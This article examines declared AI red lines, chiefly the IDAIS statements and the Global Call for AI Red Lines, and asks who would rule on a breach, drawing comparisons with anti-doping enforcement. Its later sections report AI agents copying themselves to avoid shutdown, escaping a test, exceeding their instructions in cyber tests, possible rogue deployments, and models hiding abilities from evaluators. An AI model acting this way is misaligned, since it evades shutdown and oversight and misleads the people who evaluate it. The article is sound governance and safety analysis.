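# AI red lines and the question of who would rule that one had been crossed

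## What is an AI red line, and what does it take to rule that one has been crossed?

An AI red line is a declared limit on what AI systems may do, or what people may do with them, that holds regardless of the benefits of crossing it. The idea comes largely from arms control. *Open Problems in AI Risk Modeling* (Jackson, Raman and colleagues, 2026) traces it to the bans on chemical weapons, biological weapons and anti-personnel landmines, which rest on the claim that some risks call for prohibition, not just management.

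The two best-known sets of AI red lines are declarations. The *Consensus Statement on Red Lines in Artificial Intelligence* came out of a March 2024 meeting in Beijing, part of the International Dialogues on AI Safety (IDAIS), which have brought together Chinese, Western and other scientists since 2023. The *Global Call for AI Red Lines*, launched at the UN General Assembly on 22 September 2025, asked governments for an enforceable agreement by the end of 2026. Neither created a body with the power to rule that someone has crossed a line. If a company's model did something on one of these lists and the company denied it, who would determine whether there had been a breach, and what would follow if there had?

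A red line is appealing because no one has to weigh whether crossing it is justified. In *AI Researchers' Views on Automating AI R&D and Intelligence Explosions* (2026), an interview study, a former researcher at a leading AI laboratory called red lines "the dumbest possible supervisor but the most trustworthy". But such a rule also stops people who have a good reason to cross it, and other participants worried that a line drawn too early would hold back useful work in this way.

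### Uses, behaviours and capabilities

A use line limits what people do with AI. The standard example is that humans should keep control over decisions to use nuclear weapons, a principle that Joe Biden, then US president, and Xi Jinping endorsed in November 2024 (The News International, *US, Chinese security experts propose nuclear-style safeguards for military AI*, 2026). A commander who handed launch authority to software would cross that line however well the software worked.

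A behaviour line limits what a system itself does, whoever asked for it. The World Economic Forum's *AI red lines* (2025), by the computer scientist Stuart Russell and eight co-authors, lists breaking into computer systems without authorisation as one example. Use lines and behaviour lines can both apply to the same subject, such as surveillance. A ban on using AI for mass surveillance in public spaces is a use line. A rule that an AI agent (a system that carries out tasks on its own) must never spy through webcams, even where spying would help with a legitimate request, is a behaviour line. If the agent breaks that rule, the person who made the request may have done nothing wrong.

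A capability line limits what a system is able to do, whether or not it has ever done it. The *Global Call for AI Red Lines* gives the example of a ban on developing or deploying systems "capable of replicating or significantly improving themselves without explicit human authorization". The World Economic Forum version instead limits conduct, saying that AI systems must not autonomously create copies of themselves. A model that could copy itself to another server but has never tried breaches the Global Call's version and complies with the Forum's.

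Both texts sort red lines into uses and behaviours only, and the campaign describes behaviours as what systems "can do", which includes capabilities. Capabilities are better treated separately because the evidence differs. An incident can show that a system crossed a behaviour line, but the evidence for a capability line has to come mainly from tests, ideally before release. *Mapping General-Purpose AI Governance in Twenty AI Middle-Power Jurisdictions* (2026) finds that the international debate is largely about capabilities and puts the burden on developers to show, before a model reaches the market, that the model lacks a specified dangerous capability. Use lines work more like ordinary law. According to the World Economic Forum text, authorities would enforce them mostly through penalties after the fact, and would add design requirements beforehand for behaviour lines.

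### Red lines and risk thresholds

AI companies already publish softer limits in their frontier safety frameworks, which are company policies for frontier AI, the most capable general-purpose models of the time. Each framework names capability thresholds and the steps the company will take when a model reaches one. At the 2024 Seoul AI summit, 27 countries and the EU also committed to identifying risk thresholds that frontier systems must not cross "without effective mitigation", according to *AI governance through global red lines can help prevent unacceptable risks*.

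A red line must not be crossed whatever safeguards are in place, whereas a threshold determines when a company must add safeguards. If a model has a specified capability, the company must add a specified safeguard, such as tighter information security or a pause in deployment. Reaching the threshold doesn't break the company's policy, but carrying on without the required safeguard does.

In practice people blur the distinction between red lines and thresholds. The *Global Call for AI Red Lines* presents the company frameworks as red lines that are already coming into use. It quotes OpenAI's policy to "halt further development" of models with a critical level of cyber-offence capability until the company has specified adequate safeguards. The halt acts as a prohibition while it lasts, but OpenAI can end it by specifying safeguards that meet its own standard, so the policy is still a threshold,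 though a severe one.

Loose wording weakens both kinds of limit. For example, companies refer to "meaningful uplift", the extra help a model gives to someone trying to make a biological weapon. Jackson and colleagues accept that the phrase describes a real danger, but object that nobody can enforce a limit based on it consistently without a measure of how much uplift is meaningful.

### Who has to obey

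A declaration records what its signatories want, but nobody has to obey it, and a scientist who signs one does not bind her employer. A statute binds everyone within its jurisdiction, including people who opposed it. A treaty binds the states that consent to it and applies to companies through the laws those states then pass.

*An International Agreement to Prevent the Premature Creation of Artificial Superintelligence* (2025), a draft treaty, is an example of a capability line written into a treaty. Under Article I, each party undertakes not to develop artificial superintelligence and to prevent anyone else from doing so within its borders. The treaty would not bind states that did not join it.

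Red lines that a profession or company adopts for itself have less legal force. *Is open robotics innovation a threat to international peace and security?* (2026) discusses roboticists, whose own red lines could apply worldwide because they don't depend on any country's law. For the same reason, they might not give anyone a firm legal basis for holding violators to account. Moving from a declaration to a treaty is also a long process. CIVICUS's *Setting clear red lines for AI is not about stifling innovation* foresees at most a UN resolution or a joint ministerial statement by the end of 2026, and either would only open negotiations.

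### Five steps from a rule to its effect

A binding rule still needs people to apply it. Five pieces of work lie between the rule and any effect it has:

1. **Definition of the breach**: wording that separates what counts as a violation from what does not.
2. **Detection**: noticing that a violation may have happened.
3. **Fact-finding**: gathering and testing the evidence of what happened.
4. **Determination**: an authoritative ruling that the facts amount to a breach. It includes attribution, which means establishing which company, state or person is responsible.
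5. **Response**: whatever follows the ruling, from a corrective order to sanctions or a shutdown.

Proposals for AI treaties often refer to verification, meaning checks that give one party evidence that another is keeping to a rule. Verification helps detect possible violations and establish the facts, but it doesn't determine who decides whether the rule has been broken.

Doping control in sport goes through all five steps and divides them among several bodies. The World Anti-Doping Agency (WADA) publishes the rules in its *2027 World Anti-Doping Code* (2026), which takes effect on 1 January 2027.

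WADA decides which substances are prohibited and publishes the list at least once a year. Any quantity of a listed substance in an athlete's sample is a violation, unless WADA has set a limit or special criteria for that substance or the athlete has a medical exemption. The athlete's intent does not affect the finding. The athlete also cannot argue that the drug is harmless or does not improve performance, because WADA's decision to list it is final. Any dispute over what sport should forbid therefore takes place before a case begins. AI red lines are seldom this measurable. The World Economic Forum paper says a red line should be clear, obviously unacceptable to cross and universal in application. It concedes that its own line against advising on weapons of mass destruction is not clear, because what counts as effective advice depends on the user's intent and existing knowledge.

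Anti-doping organisations, which include national agencies and each sport's international federation, are responsible for detecting doping. They may demand a sample at any time and place, and the athletes they watch most closely have to report their whereabouts. Three missed tests or filing failures within twelve months count as a violation. Evading a test normally brings a four-year ban, which is also the starting penalty for many of the listed drugs, so an athlete gains little by evading one.

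Laboratories do the central part of the fact-finding, and if a violation is based on a positive test, the result must come from a laboratory that WADA has accredited or approved. An athlete can ask to have a second sample, the B sample, analysed to check the result from the A sample. The rules presume that the laboratory worked properly. But if the athlete shows a departure from the laboratory standard that could reasonably have caused the positive result, the anti-doping organisation must prove that the departure did not cause it.

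An impartial and operationally independent hearing panel decides the case, not the laboratory. The organisation that ordered the test normally brings the case and must prove the violation to the panel's "comfortable satisfaction", a standard above the balance of probability and below proof beyond reasonable doubt. In international cases, the athlete, the federation, the national agency and WADA can all appeal to the Court of Arbitration for Sport (CAS), which hears the case afresh. Attribution is easy in doping cases because the sample came from a known person and athletes are responsible for whatever is in their bodies. It can be harder when an AI system breaks into a network, because one company may have trained the system, another may run it, and a user may have given the instructions.

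An athlete who fails a doping test at a competition automatically loses the result and any medal and prize money. A four-year ban can drop to two years if the athlete shows how the substance got into their body and that the violation was unintentional, or to nothing if the athlete bore no fault at all. For many drugs, the anti-doping organisation must also provisionally suspend the athlete when it gives notice of the positive test, so that the athlete can't keep competing while waiting for a hearing.

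The separation is imperfect, since WADA writes the list, accredits the laboratories and can appeal the verdicts, but whoever brings the charge does not make the final ruling. The rules also cover organisations that would prefer not to rule. A decision not to bring a case can be appealed, and if an organisation misses a reasonable deadline set by WADA for a decision, WADA can go to CAS as though the organisation had cleared the athlete.

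All of this authority depends on athletes' consent to the rules, which they must give in order to take part. Sports bodies can exclude those who refuse. AI developers face no such condition, though IDAIS proposes a similar one, which would make access to global markets depend on a country's regulations.

### When nobody rules

Twenty-three Chinese swimmers tested positive for trimetazidine, a heart drug, and no tribunal ever decided whether they had broken the rules. China's anti-doping agency, CHINADA, concluded that they had accidentally ingested it at a hotel where traces of the drug turned up in the kitchen, the Honolulu Star-Advertiser reported, and it brought no cases. The World Anti-Doping Agency (WADA) could have appealed to the Court of Arbitration for Sport (CAS) but decided not to, saying that it had no evidence to challenge the Chinese findings and that outside lawyers had advised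 against an appeal.

In April 2024 WADA asked Eric Cottier, a Swiss prosecutor, to review its handling of the case. His terms of reference, printed in WADA's *Case of the 23 swimmers who tested positive for trimetazidine* (2024), asked whether WADA had shown bias or other impropriety and whether its decision not to appeal was reasonable. They did not ask him to rule on the swimmers. Cottier cleared WADA on both questions, but his full report criticized CHINADA much more strongly. Swimming World's *Final Report on Chinese Doping Cases Casts Blame on CHINADA* quotes his finding that CHINADA's handling of the case "deviated significantly and fundamentally" from the required procedures. Cottier's report added that the athletes escaped any recorded violation because WADA did not appeal.

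Both sides said Cottier's report supported them. WADA's director general, Olivier Niggli, told reporters that Cottier had confirmed that there was no bias and that the decision was reasonable, according to ABC News' *Lawyer says Chinese doping case handled 'reasonably'*. Travis Tygart, the head of the US Anti-Doping Agency (USADA), said in a statement that the report "only validates our concerns". The two agencies also disagree about what the rules required. In its *Response to WADA’s Flawed FAQ Document*, USADA argues that CHINADA had to record violations, announce them and disqualify the results even if the kitchen was to blame.

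A hearing might well have reached the same result, a finding of contamination and no bans. But it would have given the swimmers a ruling to point to and their critics published reasons to attack or appeal. An investigator's report, however careful, could not replace a ruling, because nobody had agreed to accept his answer as final or asked him the main question.

The 2027 Code has a procedure that would apply to such a case. An organisation that wants to drop a positive test must first obtain a written opinion from an independent expert, and the parties with a right of appeal receive both the opinion and the decision. WADA gives the example of several athletes who probably took in a drug from one contaminated source. A tribunal still rules only if one of those parties appeals.

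Neither the Beijing statement nor the campaign at the UN provides a tribunal for disputes over AI red lines. Each company or government would judge by its own evidence and its own reading of the line. Sport could let the argument over the swimmers drag on, but The News International describes a case in which an AI system interferes with a nuclear command network and Washington or Beijing has only minutes to judge what part the other government played.

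## What have scientists and campaigners declared, and whom did they name to enforce it?

The IDAIS scientists issued five joint statements between October 2023 and April 2026. Only the Beijing statement is mainly about red lines, but the other four contain many of the group's proposals on enforcement. The Global Call had a far wider set of backers, including former presidents and prime ministers.

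### A shutdown rule without any lines

The first dialogue took place at Ditchley Park near Oxford on 31 October 2023, shortly before the UK's AI Safety Summit. Its conveners were Yoshua Bengio and Andrew Yao, who have both won the Turing Award (computing's highest prize), Stuart Russell, and Ya-Qin Zhang of Tsinghua University in Beijing.

In the statement from that meeting, IDAIS (2023) recommended "clear red lines that, if crossed, mandate immediate termination of an AI system", including every copy. The participants did not list the lines. They wanted developers to show "to regulators' satisfaction" that a system would not cross one, before deployment and, for the most advanced models, also during training. Governments would register models above a certain capability, monitor large data centres, track AI incidents and require independent audits.

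This response is more definite than any in the Beijing and Venice statements, but it would be hard to carry out. A company can switch off a model that runs on its own servers, but some developers publish their models' weights, the numbers that make up a trained model, and cannot recall them once other people have downloaded them. The Oxford group wanted the register to cover open-source copies too, which might help a regulator find some of them but would not delete them.

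Regulators in this scheme judge a developer's evidence before a system is used. The group did not say who would decide that a system already in use had crossed a line, although the duty to terminate the system depends on that decision.

### The five Beijing lines

The second meeting, held in Beijing on 10 and 11 March 2024, produced the list of lines. The organisers' page, *International Dialogues on AI Safety*, lists 25 signatories, including the four conveners and Geoffrey Hinton, another Turing Award winner. The Chinese signatories included Xue Lan, a Tsinghua dean who works on AI governance, and Fu Ying, a former vice foreign minister. Signatories from industry included Zhang Peng, chief executive of the AI developer Zhipu AI, and Li Hang, head of research at ByteDance, but no signatory worked for a leading Western AI company.

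They agreed on five lines and expected to add more at later meetings:

- Autonomous replication or improvement: a system must not be capable of copying or upgrading itself unless people explicitly approve and help. Creating a new system of similar or greater ability counts as well.
- Power seeking: no system should take actions that unduly increase its power and influence.
- Assisting weapon development: no system should substantially increase people's ability to design weapons of mass destruction, or violate the conventions on biological and chemical weapons.
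- Cyberattacks: no system should be able to carry out, on its own, cyberattacks that cause serious financial losses or equivalent harm.
- Deception: no system should be able to consistently mislead its designers or regulators about how likely or able it is to cross any of the other lines.

The Beijing list's lines on replication, cyberattacks and deception restrict what an AI system is able to do, while its line on power seeking restricts how the system behaves. The weapons line mostly depends on how much the system adds to its users' abilities. None of the five restricts what people use AI for, so a government that used it for mass surveillance, or gave it control of nuclear weapons, would not breach the list.

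Tests for the other four red lines rely on the one against deception, because a clean result is very weak evidence if a model can hide its abilities from the people testing it.

### Market access and the burden of proof

The Beijing signatories added what they called a roadmap to enforcement. Governments would start by registering AI models and training runs above set thresholds of computing power or capability. IDAIS wanted registration to let governments see the most advanced AI within their borders and give them ways to stop dangerous models from being distributed and operated. National regulators would then adopt requirements that match a global standard. An international audit would check each country's regulations against that standard, and access to global markets would depend on the result.

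This audit would examine a country's rules, not a particular model or incident. Suppose a model built in a country with excellent regulations carries out a damaging cyberattack on its own. The auditors may already have passed that country, but their finding would not settle whether the company had crossed the line. The national regulator would have to decide, and it might be reluctant to rule against one of the country's most valuable companies.

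The penalty would also fall on every AI company in a country that failed the audit, including the careful ones, but would barely affect a developer that kept a dangerous model for its own use. The signatories thought the market condition would effectively prevent the development of forbidden systems as well as their deployment. That is plausible for companies that need foreign customers, but much less so for a military laboratory.

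The statement also calls for multilateral institutions and agreements, with enforcement mechanisms, to govern artificial general intelligence (AI that matches or exceeds people across most kinds of work). The signatories did not describe these institutions, which could be a court, an inspectorate or a regular meeting of ministers.

The clearest rule in the Beijing roadmap puts the burden of proof on developers, who must "convincingly demonstrate" that their systems will not cross the lines, for example through rigorous tests, quantitative guarantees or mathematical proofs. In sport, by contrast, an anti-doping organisation has to prove the violation. There is a good argument for putting the burden on developers before release, when they hold most of the evidence and a regulator can simply wait. But the roadmap does not specify whom they have to convince, or whether the burden would stay with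 them after an incident, when a finding could mean penalties and not just a delay.

On the second day the scientists presented the lines to senior Chinese officials and to company executives. The officials "expressed enthusiasm", according to the organisers' account, *Scientists Call For International Cooperation on AI Red Lines*, but this did not commit them to anything.

### Venice: someone to convince

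The third dialogue, in September 2024, addressed enforcement of the Beijing red lines, according to the organisers' *Scientists Call for Global AI Safety Preparedness to Avert Catastrophic Risks* (2024). The resulting statement, IDAIS's *Consensus Statement on AI Safety as a Global Public Good* (2024), is the most detailed of the five on enforcement and filled in part of what the Beijing text had left out. Developers would have to demonstrate to domestic authorities that their systems would not cross red lines such as those set in Beijing.

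Under the scheme, experts first set early-warning thresholds, levels of capability at which a model may be close to crossing a red line. A model below these thresholds needs only limited testing, but the developer of a model above them has to submit a safety case, which the signatories defined as a quantitative analysis that would convince the scientific community that the system's design is safe. The signatories borrowed the idea from other branches of engineering where failures can kill people. They wanted safety cases because tests can reveal a danger but give only a coarse picture of a model and cannot guarantee that it is safe.

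Outside auditors would check the developer's claims before deployment, with enough access to its staff, systems and records to do so. For models above the thresholds, states "could require that independent experts approve" the safety case before the developer trains the model further or releases it. These experts are the closest thing to judges in the IDAIS texts, but they would be ruling on a prediction that a system will not cross a line, and the proposal is optional.

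For models already released, the signatories wanted continuing checks on behaviour, central databases of AI incidents, and automatic controls that shut a model down if someone runs it outside the conditions its safety case assumed. These measures would detect trouble and in some cases stop it, but a record that a model had been shut down would not establish who was responsible.

The Venice statement was also the first to describe an international body. The body would bring together national AI safety authorities and ensure that states adopted a minimum set of measures for registering models, disclosing information about them and setting tripwires. Over time it could set verification standards and use them to enforce each country's version of the safety rules. The signatories again suggested loss of market access as the penalty, and said that states could enforce the standards on one another.

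Mutual enforcement of this kind is weak when a few countries build most of the frontier systems. If the United States accused China of tolerating a breach, or the reverse, both would have a vote or a veto in most bodies they were willing to join, and each would have to decide whether to close its own market to the other. The Venice group did not say how the body would make a decision that one of its largest members opposed. The group described the body as an initial way to coordinate and accepted that states would eventually have to go further.

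To address mistrust between states, it proposed global funds, paid for by many governments and philanthropists, for research into ways of checking a developer's test results, and later the claims of other states, without exposing secrets. These methods might include independent audits, software records that an inspector can examine, and mechanisms built into AI chips. Better verification would narrow disputes about facts, but even states that accepted the same facts could disagree about whether they amounted to a breach.

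### Shanghai and London

At the fourth dialogue, held in Shanghai from 22 to 25 July 2025, the scientists declared that some existing systems already show "the capability and propensity to undermine their creators' safety and control efforts". Earlier statements had placed most of the risk in the future. Concordia AI, a Beijing-based AI safety organisation whose chief executive signed the statement, calls this the main change in its *Special Edition* newsletter and notes that much of the rest repeats earlier positions.

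The Shanghai statement calls for "Global Verifiable Red Lines" on actions that AI must never take, with an international body to coordinate standards and verification. This shifts the emphasis from capabilities towards behaviour, and "verifiable" implies that a good line is one where evidence can show whether it has been crossed. The organisers' summary mentions no power for the body to rule on a breach. It repeats the demand that developers provide assurance of safety through rigorous evaluations, attempts to make the model misbehave, and monitoring before and after deployment.

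The fifth dialogue met at the Royal Society in London from 17 to 19 April 2026 and dealt with the more immediate problem of people using AI to attack computer systems or make biological weapons. Tsinghua IIIS's *Tsinghua experts and global AI leaders sign the IDAIS London Declaration* (2026) reports that the signatories expected people or groups with minimal resources to gain some of the cyberattack capabilities of states within a year. The statement recommends thresholds of cyber capability that trigger a delayed release and testing before deployment, but it does not use the term "red line".

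Even so, the London text is firmer than its predecessors on two points that matter for enforcement. The full statement, which appears in Tsinghua AIR's *Yoshua Bengio、姚期智、张亚勤:防范人工智能驱动的攻击行为对社会造成大范围危害* (2026), calls on governments and developers to put the cyber thresholds into "a legal compact rather than voluntary commitments alone". It also calls for public authorities to get early access to models that could help someone make a biological weapon and run their own evaluations, "so consequential judgements are not left to developers alone". The signatories modelled this on biosafety levels, which set stricter precautions for laboratories handling more dangerous organisms.

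The last two words of that phrase are a concession to the companies, because developers would still take part in the judgement and would set the cyber thresholds jointly with governments. The response is also milder, since a delay need not be permanent and gives defenders time to repair weaknesses before a model becomes widely available. The signatories thought delays especially important for models with published weights, because releasing weights is irreversible. Under the Oxford rule of 2023, governments would have had to terminate every copy of such a model after a breach. The London proposal is meant to take effect while there is still only one copy to control.

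### The Global Call

The *Global Call for AI Red Lines* asked governments to agree on red lines that are "operational, with robust enforcement mechanisms" by the end of 2026. Three organisations led the campaign: the French Center for AI Safety (CeSIA), The Future Society, which works on AI governance, and the Center for Human-Compatible Artificial Intelligence at Berkeley, which Russell founded. Maria Ressa, a journalist who won the Nobel Peace Prize, announced the call to the UN General Assembly in September 2025.

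By the end of July 2026 the campaign counted among its signatories more than 300 prominent individuals, over 90 organisations, 15 winners of Nobel prizes or the Turing Award, and 11 former heads of state and ministers. At least ten of the Beijing signatories also signed this text, including Hinton, Bengio, Yao, Russell and Zhang, so the two declarations are not independent. The new names include Mary Robinson, a former president of Ireland, the economist Joseph Stiglitz, and Ahmet Üzümcü, who used to run the Organisation for the Prohibition of Chemical Weapons. OpenAI's chief scientist, Jakub Pachocki, and Anthropic's chief information security officer, Jason Clinton, signed, though their employers did not. The Chinese company Z.ai (formerly Zhipu AI) is the only major developer of frontier models among the signatory organisations.

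The broad coalition agreed on very little detail. The organisers say that the campaign "does not focus on endorsing any specific red lines" and that scientists and diplomats will have to define them. Gizmodo's *AI Experts Urgently Call on Governments to Think About Maybe Doing Something* mocked this as an invitation to governments to make up their own rules. The organisers had a reason to avoid specifics, because PauseAI, which wants a halt to frontier development, would probably not have signed the same list of prohibitions as OpenAI's chief scientist. But the choice also left governments about fifteen months to both write the lines and agree to them, and no one can rule on a breach until the lines are written.

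The campaign's examples go well beyond the Beijing list. Several would prohibit particular uses of AI. Besides nuclear command and mass surveillance, these include weapons that kill without meaningful human control, systems that deceive people into thinking they are talking to a human, child sexual abuse material, and the use of superhuman persuasion to manipulate whole populations. Under behaviours, besides self-replication, the organisers list the uncontrolled release of AI agents that can disrupt critical infrastructure and systems that help people develop weapons of mass destruction.

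Another example is the "termination principle", a ban on developing any system that people could not shut down immediately if they lost control of it. The Oxford scientists wanted governments to terminate a system that crossed a line, and this principle would forbid building one that could not be terminated. Read strictly, it would rule out publishing the weights of any model that might get out of control, though the campaign does not draw that conclusion.

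The organisers cite a dispute from early 2026 as evidence that some lines already hold in practice. Anthropic's $200 million contract with the US Department of War ruled out using its models for mass domestic surveillance or fully autonomous weapons. The company refused to drop either limit, and more than a thousand Google and OpenAI employees wrote an open letter asking their own employers to hold to the same ones. Anthropic did enforce a line on how AI is used, but it could do so only by withholding its own product, which gave it no power over what the department bought from anyone else.

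### "Who would enforce these red lines?"

The campaign concedes that "there is no single global authority for AI" and proposes dividing enforcement among three levels. A treaty would harmonise the rules so that companies could not escape them by moving to a more lenient country. National governments would turn the treaty into domestic law, with regulators that license advanced systems, require safety audits and impose severe penalties. An impartial technical body, modelled on organisations such as the International Atomic Energy Agency, which inspects nuclear facilities, could write common auditing procedures and independently verify that systems from any company or country comply. The organisers think the existing network of national AI safety institutes could help.

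The plan says who would carry out most of the five steps from a rule to its effect. States define the breach in the treaty, the technical body and national auditors detect problems and find facts, and national regulators punish. It is less clear who would determine that a breach had occurred. Checking whether a system complies comes close to ruling that it does not, but the organisers do not say whether a negative result would bind anyone, or whose view would prevail if the technical body reported a breach and the company's own government disagreed.

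Elsewhere the organisers say that any treaty should include a clear list of prohibitions, verification that others can audit, and an independent body, set up by the parties, to oversee implementation. That oversight could include ruling on individual cases, or it could mean collecting annual reports. Niki Iliadis of The Future Society, one of the lead organisers, went further at the launch, telling The Verge that the world would eventually need an independent institution "with teeth" to define, monitor and enforce the lines. Such an institution would make the rules, investigate breaches and punish them, whereas the campaign's published plan leaves penalties to national governments.

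### Progress towards the deadline

In the six months after the launch, the campaign held six workshops in five countries, alongside larger events such as the AI Impact Summit in Delhi and a conference at UNESCO in Paris. A workshop in London drew 76 experts from 16 countries. The campaign reports that officials from the EU, the UK, Brazil, India, Singapore, Japan, Canada and Denmark took part. It lists no officials from the United States or China, though researchers from frontier companies in the US and "the East" attended.

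According to the organisers, the same six risk domains came up independently at every workshop:

- help with chemical, biological, radiological or nuclear weapons
- loss of control
- offensive cyber capabilities
- lethal autonomous weapons
- mass manipulation
- children's safety

This is some evidence that people from different countries worry about the same things. It is weaker evidence of an emerging agreement, because the campaign convened the workshops itself and people who attend a workshop on red lines tend to favour them. A domain is also much broader than a red line, so two governments can both name offensive cyber capabilities as a concern while each keeps building them.

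The six domains also fit existing law poorly. *Mapping General-Purpose AI Governance in Twenty AI Middle-Power Jurisdictions* finds that, on a strict reading, the largest body of binding AI prohibitions in its sample falls outside them. The six domains omit mass surveillance, although the campaign still lists it as an example. A treaty built only on these domains could therefore leave out some of the prohibitions that countries have already enacted.

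The campaign also says that political leaders, including China's premier, Li Qiang, support binding international guardrails. In the July 2025 speech that Concordia AI covered, Li asked for more consensus on balancing development with safety and argued that humans should always control AI. He also proposed a global AI cooperation organisation whose stated aims included stronger coordination of governance, but the announcement gave few details and no timetable. These positions are consistent with the campaign's purpose, but they do not amount to a commitment to a binding rule.

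As of the end of July 2026, the organisers' account of their progress listed meetings and upcoming diplomatic opportunities, but no agreement between governments. By early December, with less than four weeks left in the year, governments had still not reached an international agreement on AI red lines.

In October 2025 the Future of Life Institute, a campaigning organisation, published the Statement on Superintelligence, which calls for a ban on developing AI that would far outperform people at nearly all mental work. The ban would last until there was broad scientific agreement that developers could build such systems safely, and strong public support for doing so. This red line is defined by capability and could be lifted, but the statement does not say who would judge whether the conditions had been met. In September 2026 Volker Türk, the UN High Commissioner for Human Rights, also called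 for red lines. His office can investigate and publicise abuses, but it cannot issue a binding ruling against a company or a state.

The table lists each text's provisions for enforcing a red line. None of the texts is legally binding, so the second column shows which parties the signatories want governments to bind.

| Text | Whom it would bind | Who finds the facts | Who determines a breach | Response |
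|---|---|---|---|---|
| IDAIS, Oxford, October 2023 | Developers, through national law | Developers and independent auditors | Regulators, before deployment and during training; nobody named afterwards | Immediate termination of the system and all copies |
| IDAIS, Beijing, March 2024 | Developers, through national law; states, through market access | Developers; an international audit of each country's regulations | Nobody named for a breach by a system | Loss of access to global markets for countries that fail the audit |
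| IDAIS, Venice, September 2024 | Developers and states | Independent auditors; later, states checking one another | Domestic authorities, perhaps with independent experts, before deployment; nobody named afterwards | Restricted market access; contingency plans; automatic shutdown in some cases |
| IDAIS, Shanghai, July 2025 (organisers' summary) | Developers and states | Developers, with an international body coordinating verification | Nobody named | None named |
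| Global Call, September 2025 | States, by treaty; developers, through national law | National auditors and an international technical body | Not specified; national regulators by implication | Severe penalties under national law |
| Statement on Superintelligence, October 2025 | Anyone developing superintelligence | Nobody named | Nobody named | None beyond the ban itself |
| IDAIS, London, April 2026 | Developers, through a legal compact on cyber thresholds | Developers and government evaluators | Public authorities together with developers | Delayed release and restricted access |

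## Could anyone tell from the evidence that a declared line had been crossed?

The five Beijing lines total fewer than 120 words, and a judge would have to interpret at least one term in each before evidence could settle a case. The scientists knew that the wording needed more work, and IDAIS asked for methods to turn the lines into tests "prior to there being a meaningful risk of them being crossed". More than two years later, people still disagree about whether AI systems have crossed the line on replication and self-improvement.

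### The words a judge would have to interpret

Under the replication line, no system should be able to copy or improve itself "without explicit human approval and assistance". Suppose a company approves a research run in which AI agents build a better model without human help. The agents had approval but no assistance, so they crossed the line if it requires both, but not if either is enough. If either is enough, a company could automate its research completely as long as someone approved it.

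"Explicit" approval is also unclear, because it could mean permission for each copy or a standing permission for all of them. Anthropic reports in *When AI builds itself* that agents at the company can already delegate hours of work to other agents. A judge who required a human decision each time an agent started another copy of the same model might find breaches every day, while one who accepted standing permission would find very few.

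The line on power seeking forbids actions that "unduly" increase a system's power and influence, which implies that some increases are acceptable. An agent that asks for an administrator's password to repair a server gains some power, and it has more than it needs if it keeps the password afterwards. To decide whether an increase was undue, a judge would have to know how much access the task required and what the operator had allowed. The developer could also argue that the agent picked up the extra access by accident and wasn't seeking it, which would be hard to settle from logs because they can show what an agent did but are much weaker evidence of its purpose.

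For weapons, "substantially" is hard to judge because it depends on what the model is compared with. A model may help a beginner a great deal and a trained biologist hardly at all. It may add a lot compared with a library but nothing compared with a rival's model released a month earlier. If judges used the rival's model as the baseline, a series of companies could each add a little without any of them ever crossing the line.

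Measuring the increase is hard too. Researchers can compare people who have access to a model with people who don't, but they can't let either group build a weapon, so they use safer substitute tasks. Jackson and colleagues, who held a workshop with 22 experts on AI risk modelling, report no consensus on the best methods. Engineers can specify most of the ways a nuclear plant might fail, but a general-purpose AI system works in open-ended settings where nobody can draw up such a list.

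The weapons line also forbids AI systems from violating the conventions on biological and chemical weapons. Those treaties bind states, so a judge would first have to decide what it means for an AI system to violate one.

The cyberattack line covers attacks that cause "serious financial losses or equivalent harm", but gives no figure. A million-dollar loss could close a small clinic and barely matter to a large bank. Because the line limits what a system is able to do, a judge might also have to estimate the losses that an attack in a test would have caused in the real world. In August 2026, Britain's AI Security Institute reported 19 unauthorised actions by agents running on Anthropic and OpenAI models during controlled cyber tests (Dong, 2026, *Safety of AI needs proof, not promises*). The tests caused no known harm. They are good evidence that agents exceed their instructions, but not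 that agents could cause serious losses. Even after an incident like the one in July 2026, when OpenAI's agents broke out of a test, a judge would still have to decide how much human direction stops an attack from counting as autonomous.

The deception line applies to a system that can "consistently" mislead its designers or regulators about the other four lines. A model that hides an ability in nine tests out of ten surely qualifies. It is less clear whether three out of ten would be enough, or whether fooling the regulator counts if the designers know the truth. The wording also doesn't require intent, so it might cover a model that performs badly on unfamiliar tests and leads everyone to underestimate it. Whatever the threshold, the system will have misled the people best placed to report a breach.

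### Did two models cross the replication line in 2024?

In December 2024, researchers at Fudan University in Shanghai announced that AI had already crossed one of these lines. In *Frontier AI systems have surpassed the self-replicating red line*, Pan, Dai and colleagues (2024) tested agents built on Meta's Llama-3.1-70B-Instruct and Alibaba's Qwen2.5-72B-Instruct. They told each agent to copy itself without human help. They also reported that the agents could use this ability to avoid being shut down and to create a chain of further copies.

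eWeek reported that the Llama agent succeeded in 50% of its ten trials and the Qwen agent in 90%. With so few trials, the 95% confidence intervals for the true success rates are wide, at about 19% to 81% for Llama and about 55% to nearly 100% for Qwen. But the exact rate may not matter, because the Beijing list requires consistency only for deception. On a natural reading, one genuine success is enough to show that a system can copy itself.

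A second Fudan paper, *Large language model-powered AI systems achieve self-replication with no human intervention*, followed in March 2025. It covered 32 AI systems, 11 of which replicated themselves. The paper also explains why earlier evaluations had found no such ability. Other evaluators had split replication into subtasks and reported that the systems lacked the planning, persistence and creativity to complete some of them. The Fudan team gave its systems the whole task. Both approaches were meant to measure the same capability, but they led to opposite conclusions about whether anyone had crossed the line.

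Critics mostly accepted that the agents had made copies but questioned their significance. Anyone could already download Llama and Qwen, so one more copy added little danger. A company's most advanced model normally sits behind security systems and would have to get its own weights out before it could run elsewhere. An escaped copy would then need computing power and a way to avoid being found and switched off. METR, a nonprofit in Berkeley that evaluates frontier models, judged in August 2025 that GPT-5 was unlikely to pose a catastrophic risk through this kind of "rogue replication".

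These are strong objections to treating the Fudan result as an emergency. They are weaker against the claim that the agents crossed the line, because the Beijing text forbids the ability to make a copy and doesn't mention escape or survival.

A sceptic has better arguments based on the red line's wording. The researchers set replication as a task, which arguably counts as explicit approval, so the experiment could show only that the agents needed no assistance. Even that is disputable, because the researchers also built the software that let each model act on a computer. A judge could therefore accept every measurement in both papers and still rule either way on whether the line had been crossed.

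Later evidence concerns models much more capable than the 2024 ones. For METR's *Frontier Risk Report (February to March 2026)* (2026), Anthropic, Google, Meta and OpenAI let the evaluators study AI agents in use inside the companies. According to METR's *Progress Report* (2026), the agents plausibly had both the ability and the motive to start a minimal "rogue deployment", METR's term for a group of agents that run on their own without people knowing. Such a deployment would be closer than the Fudan experiments to the danger that the Beijing scientists had in mind, since nobody would have approved the agents' activity. But this is an evaluator's judgement that a risk is plausible, and a tribunal would probably want more evidence before ruling against a company.

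### Why tests settle less than they seem to

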